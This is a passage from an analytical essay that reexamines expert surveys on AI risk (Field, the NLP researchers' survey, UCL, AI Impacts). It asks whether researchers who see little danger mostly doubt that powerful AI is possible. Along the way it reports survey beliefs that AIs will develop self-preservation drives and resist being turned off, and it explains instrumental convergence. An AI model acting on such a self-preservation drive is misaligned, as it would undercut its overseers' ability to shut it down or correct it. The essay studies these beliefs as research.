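Only statements 1 and 3 are about capability. Statement 3 measures beliefs about it more clearly, although it covers only current methods and someone could expect AGI from new ones. Statement 1 mixes a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects a catastrophic AGI in fifty years might well disagree with it, and someone who expects a harmless AGI next year might not know how to answer. Field classes statement 1 as a view about priorities rather than a technical belief.

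Yglesias's claim that optimists are doubters would hold here if more than half of the 43 percent who call the risks overstated also think AGI is too far away. The percentages in the table allow anything from no overlap to almost complete overlap. If the two answers were unrelated, 42 percent of the people who call the risks overstated would be doubters, the same share as in the whole sample. If both opinions followed bell curves, a weak correlation of a little over 0.2 would turn that share into a majority. Field writes that the "too far away" belief is highly correlated with other beliefs and plots its correlations in an appendix, but the text gives no coefficient for these two answers.

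The claim probably holds in this sample, but perhaps only narrowly, and partly because one statement already contains the words "worth worrying about".

If everyone answered both questions in each pair compared here, arithmetic gives the minimum overlap. The 77 percent who want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and the 42 percent who think AGI is too far away add up to 119 percent, so at least 19 percent of the sample agreed with both. Statement 9 doesn't mention AGI, and these people may be thinking of catastrophes from weaker systems. At least 20 percent agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since a person who hears talk of a 50 percent chance of extinction but believes the chance is 5 percent would agree with both.

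The averages by occupation look more favourable to Yglesias. Safety researchers are the most worried group and also the most inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI. But the shares that Field reports (66.3 percent academics, 16.3 percent industry, 9.3 percent safety researchers) fit a total of 86 people, of whom only 8 worked in safety. The safety researchers' averages probably come from seven people, since all nine averages are multiples of one seventh. The pattern reverses between the two larger groups. Industry respondents are less inclined than academics to think AGI is too far away, but more inclined to call the risks overstated. With about 14 people from industry, that difference could easily be due to chance.

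Even if the answers to statements 1 and 5 were unrelated within each occupation, the differences between the occupations' averages would produce a correlation of about 0.11 in the combined sample. Nearly all of it would come from the seven safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship.

### Linked beliefs and separate camps

Field concludes that experts fall into two groups. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" think future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AIs to develop self-preservation drives and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

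These viewpoints come from a network diagram in which Field linked each pair of beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The diagram shows the statements with the strongest correlations (4, 5, 6, 7 and 9) and how soon respondents want AGI. Statements 4, 5 and 6 cluster together and form the tool view, while 7 and 9 form the agent view.

Each dot in such a diagram is a statement, so the diagram doesn't show how many people hold each bundle of beliefs. The same lines would appear if every respondent sat somewhere on a smooth scale from "tool" to "agent", with most near the middle. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak evidence of camps. Under the bell-curve formula given earlier, it means that 58 percent of people fall on the same side of both medians, compared with 50 percent for unrelated beliefs. The diagram was also bound to look coherent because it includes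 only the strongest correlations.

The standard deviations range from 1.03 to 1.32, all below the 1.41 that evenly spread answers would give. This rules out a population split between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", but not one split between milder groups at 2 and 4, which would have a standard deviation of only 1.00. A histogram for each statement would show whether answers cluster this way.

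Other writers have already taken the link between these beliefs as evidence of distinct groups of people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, cites Field as identifying "two polarized camps" of experts, one with a low p(doom) and the other with a high one. None of the nine statements in Field's survey measures a respondent's probability of catastrophe, so the survey can't show that the distribution of p(doom) has two peaks.

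*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Luye Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis to group respondents by their whole pattern of answers. The largest group, at 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8 percent were "ambiguous", 20.6 percent positive, 9.5 percent sceptical and 0.2 percent indifferent. Perceived benefit is not the same as capability, and this method always produces groups. Still, the field is probably not split into two hostile camps, since the most common view combined high risks with high benefits.

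More important for Yglesias's claim, the five statements in Field's diagram are about whether AI will have goals, whether people can control it and how seriously to take the risk, not about how capable it will become. A person could expect machines to outperform the best scientists within a decade and still hold the tool view in full. So even if the two viewpoints were two camps, they would be divided over danger, and the "tool" camp could include both people who think AI will be limited and safe and people who think it will be powerful and safe.

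There is some evidence that researchers who see little danger may still believe powerful AI is possible. Respondents who see AI as a controllable tool tend to want AGI sooner, and Field calls the link between desired timing and views on the seriousness of the risk one of the strongest in the data. Those who want AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, against 1.8 among those who never want it built. People seldom want to hurry something they think nobody can build, so this fits poorly with the idea that researchers who see little danger mostly doubt powerful AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the answer for those who wanted the fastest progress was to develop "more powerful and more general systems as fast as possible". A researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy could choose that simply because better software is useful.

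### Whether they have heard the arguments

Field has another explanation for low concern, which is that many experts don't know the arguments for worry. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. The share who had never heard of the concept, or had only heard of it, was 33 percent for the alignment problem and 58 percent for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them. It was 63 percent for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21 percent, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

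People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation, −0.23, would have been too weak for a line in the network diagram.

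The cause could run either way. People who aren't worried about AI have little reason to read about AI safety, and the safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary because it is their job. In a small experiment Field ran, each respondent read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about technological danger, and the fourth, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, served as a baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the differences between passages were not statistically significant. If people were unconcerned mainly because they didn't know the arguments, their opinions would probably have shifted more, though a few minutes with one passage is a weak treatment and only 87 people continued past it.

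### Language researchers in 2022

An older and larger survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), gives a firmer result. It covered people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots, and ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The paper reports answers from 327 researchers with at least two recent publications at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and Twitter users probably were too.

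Michael and colleagues report that 73% of respondents agreed that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The two answers were positively correlated, but the paper does not give the coefficient in its text.

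The two percentages settle a good deal by themselves. Even if everyone who found catastrophe plausible also found revolutionary change plausible, 37 percent of respondents would be left who accepted the revolution and not the catastrophe. They would make up just over half of the people who thought AI might transform society. They would also make up 58 percent of the 64 percent who did not find catastrophe plausible. If the two answers were unrelated, that figure would be 73 percent, so with a positive correlation it should lie somewhere in between. (These figures are approximate, because the published percentages leave out people who didn't take a side.)

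In 2022, most NLP researchers who did not consider an AI catastrophe plausible did not doubt that AI could be revolutionary. Both halves of Yglesias's claim are false if "powerful" means able to cause an economic revolution, but they could still be true if it means superintelligent, since the survey didn't ask about superintelligence.

The word "plausible" also limits what the result can show, because someone could agree that revolutionary change was plausible without expecting it. In the discussion under *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an organiser's summary of the results, one reader pointed out that some people would call any probability above 1 percent plausible, while others would use the word for anything not completely impossible.

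Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. According to the same summary, some thought of a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. An unreliable program in charge of something important could cause that catastrophe without being powerful AI.

A statistical analysis of all the answers suggests that this kind of worry was common enough to be detectable. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for sets of answers that tend to vary together. Belief in revolutionary change appears in a set they label "Concern about Fast Progress", along with the beliefs that AGI is important and that recent work is a step towards it. The catastrophe question is among the strongest items in a different set, "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the views that most NLP research is dubious science and that work on explaining models is on the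 wrong track. Some of the fear of catastrophe therefore came with a low opinion of the technology. This is one tendency among many, since each set accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

Michael and colleagues also noticed that people who think language models understand language tend to think that scaling up is promising and that recent progress leads towards AGI. This pattern suggested "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions, but they warned that none of the correlations was extremely strong and that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". The same warning applies to Field's correlations.

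Twenty-three percent of respondents both expected NLP research to have a good overall effect on the world and found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible.

### AGI believers who worry about something else

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. On whether AGI is inevitable, 51 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent did neither. The questionnaire didn't define AGI or mention a date, so those who agreed could include people who don't expect AGI until 2200.

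An open question asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. Belief in AGI is therefore associated with this fear, fairly strongly in relative terms. But 95 percent of the believers named something else, and they make up about 48 percent of the sample, twice the share who disagreed that AGI is inevitable. If everyone who didn't name existential risk or alignment is counted as seeing little danger, at least half of that group are not doubters.

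However, naming another worry first is weak evidence that a researcher sees little danger. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance could still be more worried about disinformation, which is already happening. The size of the worried group also depends on how the answers are categorised. Only 3.4 percent were classed as "existential risk", a figure that Karanam uses in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* to counter media hype. Adding the related categories of alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment brings the total to as much as 12 percent.

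Believers in AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In the whole sample, 29 percent wanted that and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew (2025). So belief in AGI went with more fear of extinction in a small minority and with more enthusiasm in a larger group. Like Field's data, but from a sample nearly forty times as large, these results pose a problem for Yglesias's view, because some of the people who want fast development evidently do expect powerful AI.

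Ten percent of doubters named hype as a worry, compared with 2 percent of believers. One respondent worried that people cannot see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods".

A 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) measured doubt about current methods more directly. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the survey had 475 respondents and that 77 percent would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

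If the same people answered both questions, at least 53 percent doubted current methods and gave priority to acceptable risk. This doesn't show that they see danger, because the second question offered a choice between acceptable risk and the pursuit of AGI. Some may have chosen acceptable risk because they think AGI is out of reach.

### How doubt leads to low concern

In the earlier formula, doubt lowers the chance of powerful AI but does not change the conditional risk. Suppose one researcher gives powerful AI a 10 percent chance and puts the conditional risk at 50 percent, while another gives it a 90 percent chance and puts the conditional risk at 5 percent. If neither expects a catastrophe from weaker AI, their estimates of the overall risk are 5 and 4.5 percent, and both might tell Field that the risks are overstated. But if new results convinced both that powerful AI was certain, the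 first would raise their estimate to 50 percent, because it had been low only due to doubt, and the second would raise theirs only to 5 percent.

One respondent to Field's survey expressed doubt about capability alone in a free-text answer: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" If that is right, AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made, and safety research on today's systems may not apply to the AGI that results. It is then reasonable to work on other problems first. This argument justifies delaying safety research, but it gives no reason to think that the eventual machine would be safe, and it no longer holds if the discovery might come suddenly or if preparation would take decades.

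Another respondent wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This doubt is about what kind of thing AI is, so it could persist through almost any gain in skill, even if a system designed better experiments than any human. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that staying switched on helps a system finish a long task, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Of Field's respondents, 51 percent accepted something like this reply, agreeing that self-preservation drives will emerge.

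Doubt about powerful AI and lack of concern about its dangers may also have a common cause. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical approach, which considers the limit of very advanced systems. Someone who takes the engineering approach will tend to find both AGI and its dangers speculative. The two beliefs would then be correlated even though neither causes the other, and a better benchmark score might change that person's view of AGI without much affecting their view of its dangers.

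LeCun is the best-known expert who sees little danger from AI, and he has more than one reason. Field cites a 2023 post in which he put p(doom) below 1 percent, and *The Economics of p(doom)* turns this into "a confident 0%". LeCun doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence, but in the Munk Debate he also treated the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. That second argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away, so he would still have a reason to give a low number if he changed his mind about language models.

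Melanie Mitchell's case in the same debate rested more on doubt about powerful AI. She has also argued that general intelligence can't be separated from common sense, which makes her suspicious of stories about a brilliant machine that misses the obvious point of its instructions. On this argument, even powerful AI would pose less of this risk, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what we meant. But a machine could know what we meant without caring about it, and Mitchell's argument covers only the first of Tegmark's three parts of alignment, understanding our goals.

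The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that large language models are unreliable and won't lead to AGI by themselves, yet he still worries about AI's dangers. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and, that May, urged the US Senate to support an agency to oversee AI. He sees unreliability as part of the danger because companies sell these systems to people who trust them. The NLP researchers who imagined a malfunction launching weapons had the same worry on a larger scale.

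In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about superintelligence, but their other claims listed earlier are not doubts about what AI will be able to do. They expect slow change because firms and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology, and they are confident that AI can be controlled through ordinary measures such as monitoring and limits on access.

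O'Donovan and colleagues write that the researchers they surveyed tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. They infer this belief about capability from the researchers' worries, which are mainly about how people use AI. The survey's own question about capability gives the inference little support, since twice as many respondents thought AGI was inevitable as disagreed.

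All of these surveys predate the systems of 2026, which are far more capable than those of 2022 or 2024. That progress most weakens the belief that current methods were about to stall, and researchers who were calm only because they held it now have less reason to be. It matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption, since a model can improve greatly in a year while the hospitals and banks that might use it hardly change. Their claim about control depends on how well people restrain capable systems in practice, which capability tests don't measure. Asking Field's respondents the same nine questions again would show how much of their calm had depended on doubts about powerful AI.

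## What machine-learning researchers expect if human-level AI arrives

Some of Field's respondents may have called the risks overstated because they expected people to control AI, and others because they expected AI to stay weak. One way to separate these reasons is to ask people how things would turn out if very capable AI existed. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, does this in a long-running survey of machine-learning researchers.

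### Four rounds

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys through their publications. In 2022 it drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024; journal version 2025). That year, 15 percent of the people it contacted took part. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 addresses for the next round and got 2,052 replies, a 10 percent response rate, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

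Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues on the list. This gap matters because the people who build the largest models are an obvious group in which to look for belief in powerful AI.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives most questions to random subsets of respondents. It also words some questions in several ways and assigns the wordings at random, so that a difference between the answers reflects the wording rather than who was asked. The drawback is that, for many pairs of questions, no respondent answers both.

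The survey's central term is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what people would adopt. HLMI requires more than powerful AI does, because it includes physical work such as wiring a house.

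In the survey question most useful for testing Yglesias's claim, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The number a person gives to "extremely bad" is close to their probability of such an outcome if HLMI exists, so thinking that HLMI will never exist is no reason to give a low number.

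The match isn't exact, because "extremely bad" can cover disasters short of extinction, and "at some point" lets one person picture HLMI in 2035 and another in 2200. Respondents were also asked to suppose HLMI, while Yglesias's threshold is superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. A researcher could therefore be calm about HLMI because they doubt that anything much smarter will follow soon.

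### Hope and fear in the same answer

In 2023, 2,704 people answered this question. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent and the median was 5 percent. Grace and colleagues report what share of respondents reached each of several thresholds, and subtracting one share from the next gives an approximate distribution:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome, supposing HLMI exists | Share of respondents |
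|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

About 48 percent of respondents gave estimates between 5 and 25 percent, more than gave near-zero estimates and almost five times as many as gave high ones.

The table also shows no sign of two peaks. Because the brackets have different widths, I compare them by the share of respondents per percentage point, which falls from about 8 percent in the lowest bracket to 4, then 2, then little more than 0.1. The top bracket could still contain a cluster of answers at, say, 50 percent, but it would include at most a tenth of respondents, and rounding alone could produce it. The bottom bracket may conceal more, because it combines people who answered zero with people who answered 4 percent, and they could look like separate groups on a logarithmic axis.

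Most respondents (68.3 percent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these net optimists gave at least a 5 percent probability to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of net pessimists gave at least 5 percent to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. This conclusion can be overstated. The 5 percent thresholds are better evidence for it than the broadest figure, the 64 percent of respondents who gave some probability to both extremes, because that figure includes anyone who gave each extreme just 1 percent.

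Multiplied together, these shares imply that about 33 percent of all respondents were net optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, and about 35 percent were net optimists who gave it less. The 35 percent would count as "powerful and safe" if they also expect HLMI to arrive, but the question didn't cover that. Many may doubt that it will, as Yglesias would predict, but doubt can't be the only source of their optimism, because they were still optimistic when told to assume it would. If doubters' answers about a machine they think impossible are a good guide to how they would react to a real one, convincing this group that HLMI is coming would not by itself frighten them.

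Other answers help explain how someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and not seem worried. Around 55 percent of the researchers who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54 percent rated the alignment problem as very important or among the most important problems in the field, after reading AI Impacts' summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, in which an advanced AI gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, though respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today. These researchers seem to think the problem is real but public alarm about it is misinformed, much like the people in Field's survey who thought the risks overstated but still wanted researchers to be concerned.

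### One column per respondent

Grace and colleagues charted 800 randomly chosen answers to the five-outcome question, with one vertical column per person. They sorted the columns by an optimism score, a weighted sum of each person's five probabilities, so the chart runs from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

Sorting the responses can make them look like a gradient whatever the data are. How abruptly the columns change shows whether the respondents fall into separate camps. If 400 people were nearly sure of a good outcome and 400 nearly sure of a bad one, the chart would show two solid blocks with an abrupt change between them.

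The published percentages suggest that most researchers fall somewhere between the extremes, in a gradual distribution with a long pessimistic tail. In a random sample of 800, about 510 should assign some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 300 should give "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, and only about 80 should give it at least 25%. Some researchers at either end may put nearly all their probability on one outcome.

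The optimism score can be the same for people with very different expectations. Suppose the weights run from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. A person who puts 100 percent on "neutral" scores zero, and so does a person who puts 50 percent on each extreme. Both would appear in the middle of the chart, although the first expects HLMI to leave humanity about as well off as before and the second expects it to save or destroy us. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are too complex for a single scale from optimism to pessimism. The distinction matters for Yglesias's claim because the first person treats even HLMI as a kind of normal technology, while the second takes its power as seriously as Yudkowsky does but is unsure whether the outcome will be good or bad.

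Researchers also show little sign of seeing themselves as split into opposed camps on capability. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44 percent said "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot".

### Asking about extinction directly

Respondents also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the three told them to suppose HLMI, so the answers are closer to an overall risk. These are the 2023 results:

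| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

On the five-outcome question, 38 percent of people answered 10 percent or more, compared with between 41 and 51 percent on the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises that the four wordings got similar answers. The medians are similar, but the highest mean is twice the lowest, and the order of the means makes little sense.

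An overall risk should normally be lower than a conditional risk, because it allows for the chance that HLMI never arrives. Here the mean overall risk is 16 percent, 7 points higher than the conditional risk. The two answers are consistent only if at least those 7 points come from AI that never reaches human level. If respondents gave HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing, HLMI would account for about 7 of the 16 points, and they would have to put the risk in the remaining 20 percent of cases at about 45 percent. That is five times the risk they gave for HLMI, and it is hard to believe they meant it.

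Respondents also gave a higher mean probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, both in 2023 and in 2022 (when the means were 20.5 and 15.7 percent). Loss of control can't be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Describing a particular way for things to go wrong probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

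The question format probably accounts for much of the difference between 9 and 16 percent. People who have to divide 100 percent among five boxes tend to put something in each, which leaves less for the last one. Someone asked only about extinction may write 50 percent to mean "I don't know". The medians on these two questions are equal, so the higher mean must come mostly from a minority who gave large numbers.

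Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts framed these questions. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that more examples would lower their own respondents' estimates so drastically, because the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates. This is only weak support for their view, since people who already fear AI have more reason to think about its risks.

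The level of fear is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two. The comparison also bears on the idea that doubt about capability keeps risk estimates low. If such doubt had a strong effect, asking people to suppose HLMI exists should have produced higher estimates than leaving the matter open. It produced lower ones, so the question's format affects these answers more than any such doubt does.

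### Earlier dates, similar fears

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely signed open letters warned about AI. The expected arrival date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If expecting more capable AI makes researchers more afraid of it, their estimates of the risk should have risen too.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which HLMI reaches a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
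| Extremely bad outcome if HLMI exists, mean | 14% | 9% | |
| Share giving that outcome 10% or more | 48% | 38% | |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| The same, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Answers to the direct question about extinction hardly changed, and estimates of the conditional risk fell by about a third. On average, respondents gave slightly lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps, after a year of using chatbots, they pictured a more ordinary machine when they thought about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though the survey can't confirm that.

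The result for the extinction question is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 149 people answered it in 2022 and the answers varied widely. The true average could have changed by anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. The five-outcome question is better evidence, with 559 answers in 2022, and its answers shifted in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

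The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 5 percent in 2016, and it was still 5 percent in 2022 and 2023. In 2016, when researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, their median probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These don't add up to 100 because each is a separate median.

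The 2024 round fits the theory better. The forecast date for HLMI moved another five years closer, to 2042, and the median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10 percent. The change in opinion was smaller than the doubling suggests, because people mostly answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as half of the respondents answer 10 or more. The share who did so was between 41 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51 percent across all three wordings in 2024.

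The means changed less. The average across the three wordings was 16.6 percent in 2023, and Portfolio reports 18.2 percent from 1,489 answers in 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same 2024 figure, rounded to 18. If the 2024 answers were about as spread out as those of 2023, and the wordings appeared in similar proportions, the rise of 1.6 points is just over two standard errors, so it is probably real but small. Portfolio doesn't report the five-outcome question for 2024, so we can't tell here whether the conditional risk rose again.

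By 2024, the share of researchers who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were faster had fallen from 38 to 34 percent, and the share who preferred "much slower" progress had risen from 5 to 9 percent. But the share who saw substantial or extreme cause for concern had also fallen slightly, from 86 to 83 percent for AI-assisted false information and from 79 to 77 percent for the manipulation of public opinion.

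From 2022 to 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier, and the average answer to the extinction question rose by 2.6 points. The 2022 sample was too small to distinguish that rise from no change. Even if researchers thought HLMI no more dangerous than before, an earlier date should have raised the answers somewhat, at least among those who used to doubt that HLMI would ever arrive. The question has no time limit, so moving the date from 2060 to 2042 wouldn't affect the answers of those who were always sure HLMI would arrive. The version about the next 100 years would be more sensitive to dates, but AI Impacts only introduced it in 2023.

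### Different people each time

The surveys do not show whether researchers who came to expect HLMI sooner also became more afraid. Each round uses a new sample, and the published comparisons are between whole samples rather than the same person's answers over time.

Averages can mislead because the average estimate of risk can fall as belief in powerful AI spreads, even if becoming a believer makes people more afraid. In an invented sample of 100 researchers, 40 believe in powerful AI and put the conditional risk at 20 percent on average, while 60 doubt it and put the risk at 5 percent. The average for the whole sample is 11 percent. A year later there are 60 believers and 40 doubters, but chatbots have behaved well all year and everybody is less worried. Believers now answer 14 percent on average and doubters 2 percent, so the overall average has fallen to 9.2 percent. Believers are still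 far more afraid than doubters, and the 20 people who became believers went from 5 percent to 14, if they were typical of their groups.

The same totals could come about without anyone changing their mind. Machine learning was growing quickly in these years, and a young researcher who entered the field because of ChatGPT may hold different views from an older one who had published at the same conference since 2010. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues it surveyed in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion, but turnover of people within each venue remains a possible explanation.

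The survey rounds show that researchers' expectations about when HLMI will arrive can shift a lot without an equally large shift in fear. The 2023 round is evidence against the prediction that researchers as a group will become alarmed once they think HLMI is near. A panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, would be needed to tell whether individuals become alarmed.

### Every task and every job

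It is hard to sort researchers into believers and doubters by their date for HLMI alone. AI Impacts also asks some of them when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and full automation an even chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, since a job consists of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

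The gap has appeared in every round. It was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, when the date for full automation was 2098. Nobody has fully explained it. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The people asked about full automation first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. (The most common category for the last job was "Computer and Mathematical", which is roughly what the respondents do for a living.)
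- Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- Some may answer when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents how many years it will be until there is a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, the 50 percent point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

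AI Impacts calculates the published date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50 percent, so it is also not a typical respondent's date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. If half of a sample were certain of HLMI by 2030 and the other half were certain that it would not come before 2100, the average curve would stay at 50 percent for seventy years, even though nobody in the sample would put the probability at 50 percent during that time.

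Who counts as a "doubter" in a test of Yglesias's claim depends partly on the survey question. A researcher might expect machines to be able to do every task by 2045 but not every job until 2110. A pollster who asked about tasks would count this researcher as a believer in powerful AI, while one who asked about jobs would count them as a doubter. If the researcher also sees little danger, they are evidence against the claim in the task survey and evidence for it in the job survey.

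### The comparison nobody has printed

The most direct test would compare each researcher's predicted date for HLMI with the same researcher's estimate of the risk if it arrives. Grace and colleagues report the two sets of answers separately, but none of their paper's main results compares them person by person.

Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 gave usable dates for HLMI and 2,704 answered the five-outcome question, so at least 1,640 must have done both. That is about fifteen times the size of Field's sample. An anonymised dataset is public, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

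An analyst could use each respondent's fitted curve to find the probability they gave to HLMI by a given year, such as 2050, and compare it with the probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome if HLMI arrives. This would show how many respondents who put that conditional risk below 5 percent thought HLMI unlikely by 2050, and how many who thought it likely put the risk above 5 percent, or above 25 percent.

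The analysis would need to treat the two ways of asking for dates separately, because otherwise some people would look like doubters only because of the version they received. It would also need to account for respondents' backgrounds. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they also worry more or less than others for reasons unrelated to HLMI, the whole sample would show a link between expected dates and worry about danger even if no such link existed within any region.

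Biased selection of respondents would distort this comparison less than the headline numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. That would inflate the number of believers, but it would not by itself change the share of believers who expect safety. Selection by level of fear is a bigger problem. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many unconcerned researchers never opened the survey. If those researchers included many believers, the survey would make belief and fear look more closely linked than they are.

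## What divides forecasters who give very different extinction risks

It is impossible to tell from a low risk estimate alone why a forecaster gave it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events and how accurate their predictions are, has collected forecasters' reasons as well as their estimates. In one of its studies, people who strongly disagreed spent two months arguing with each other.

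### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

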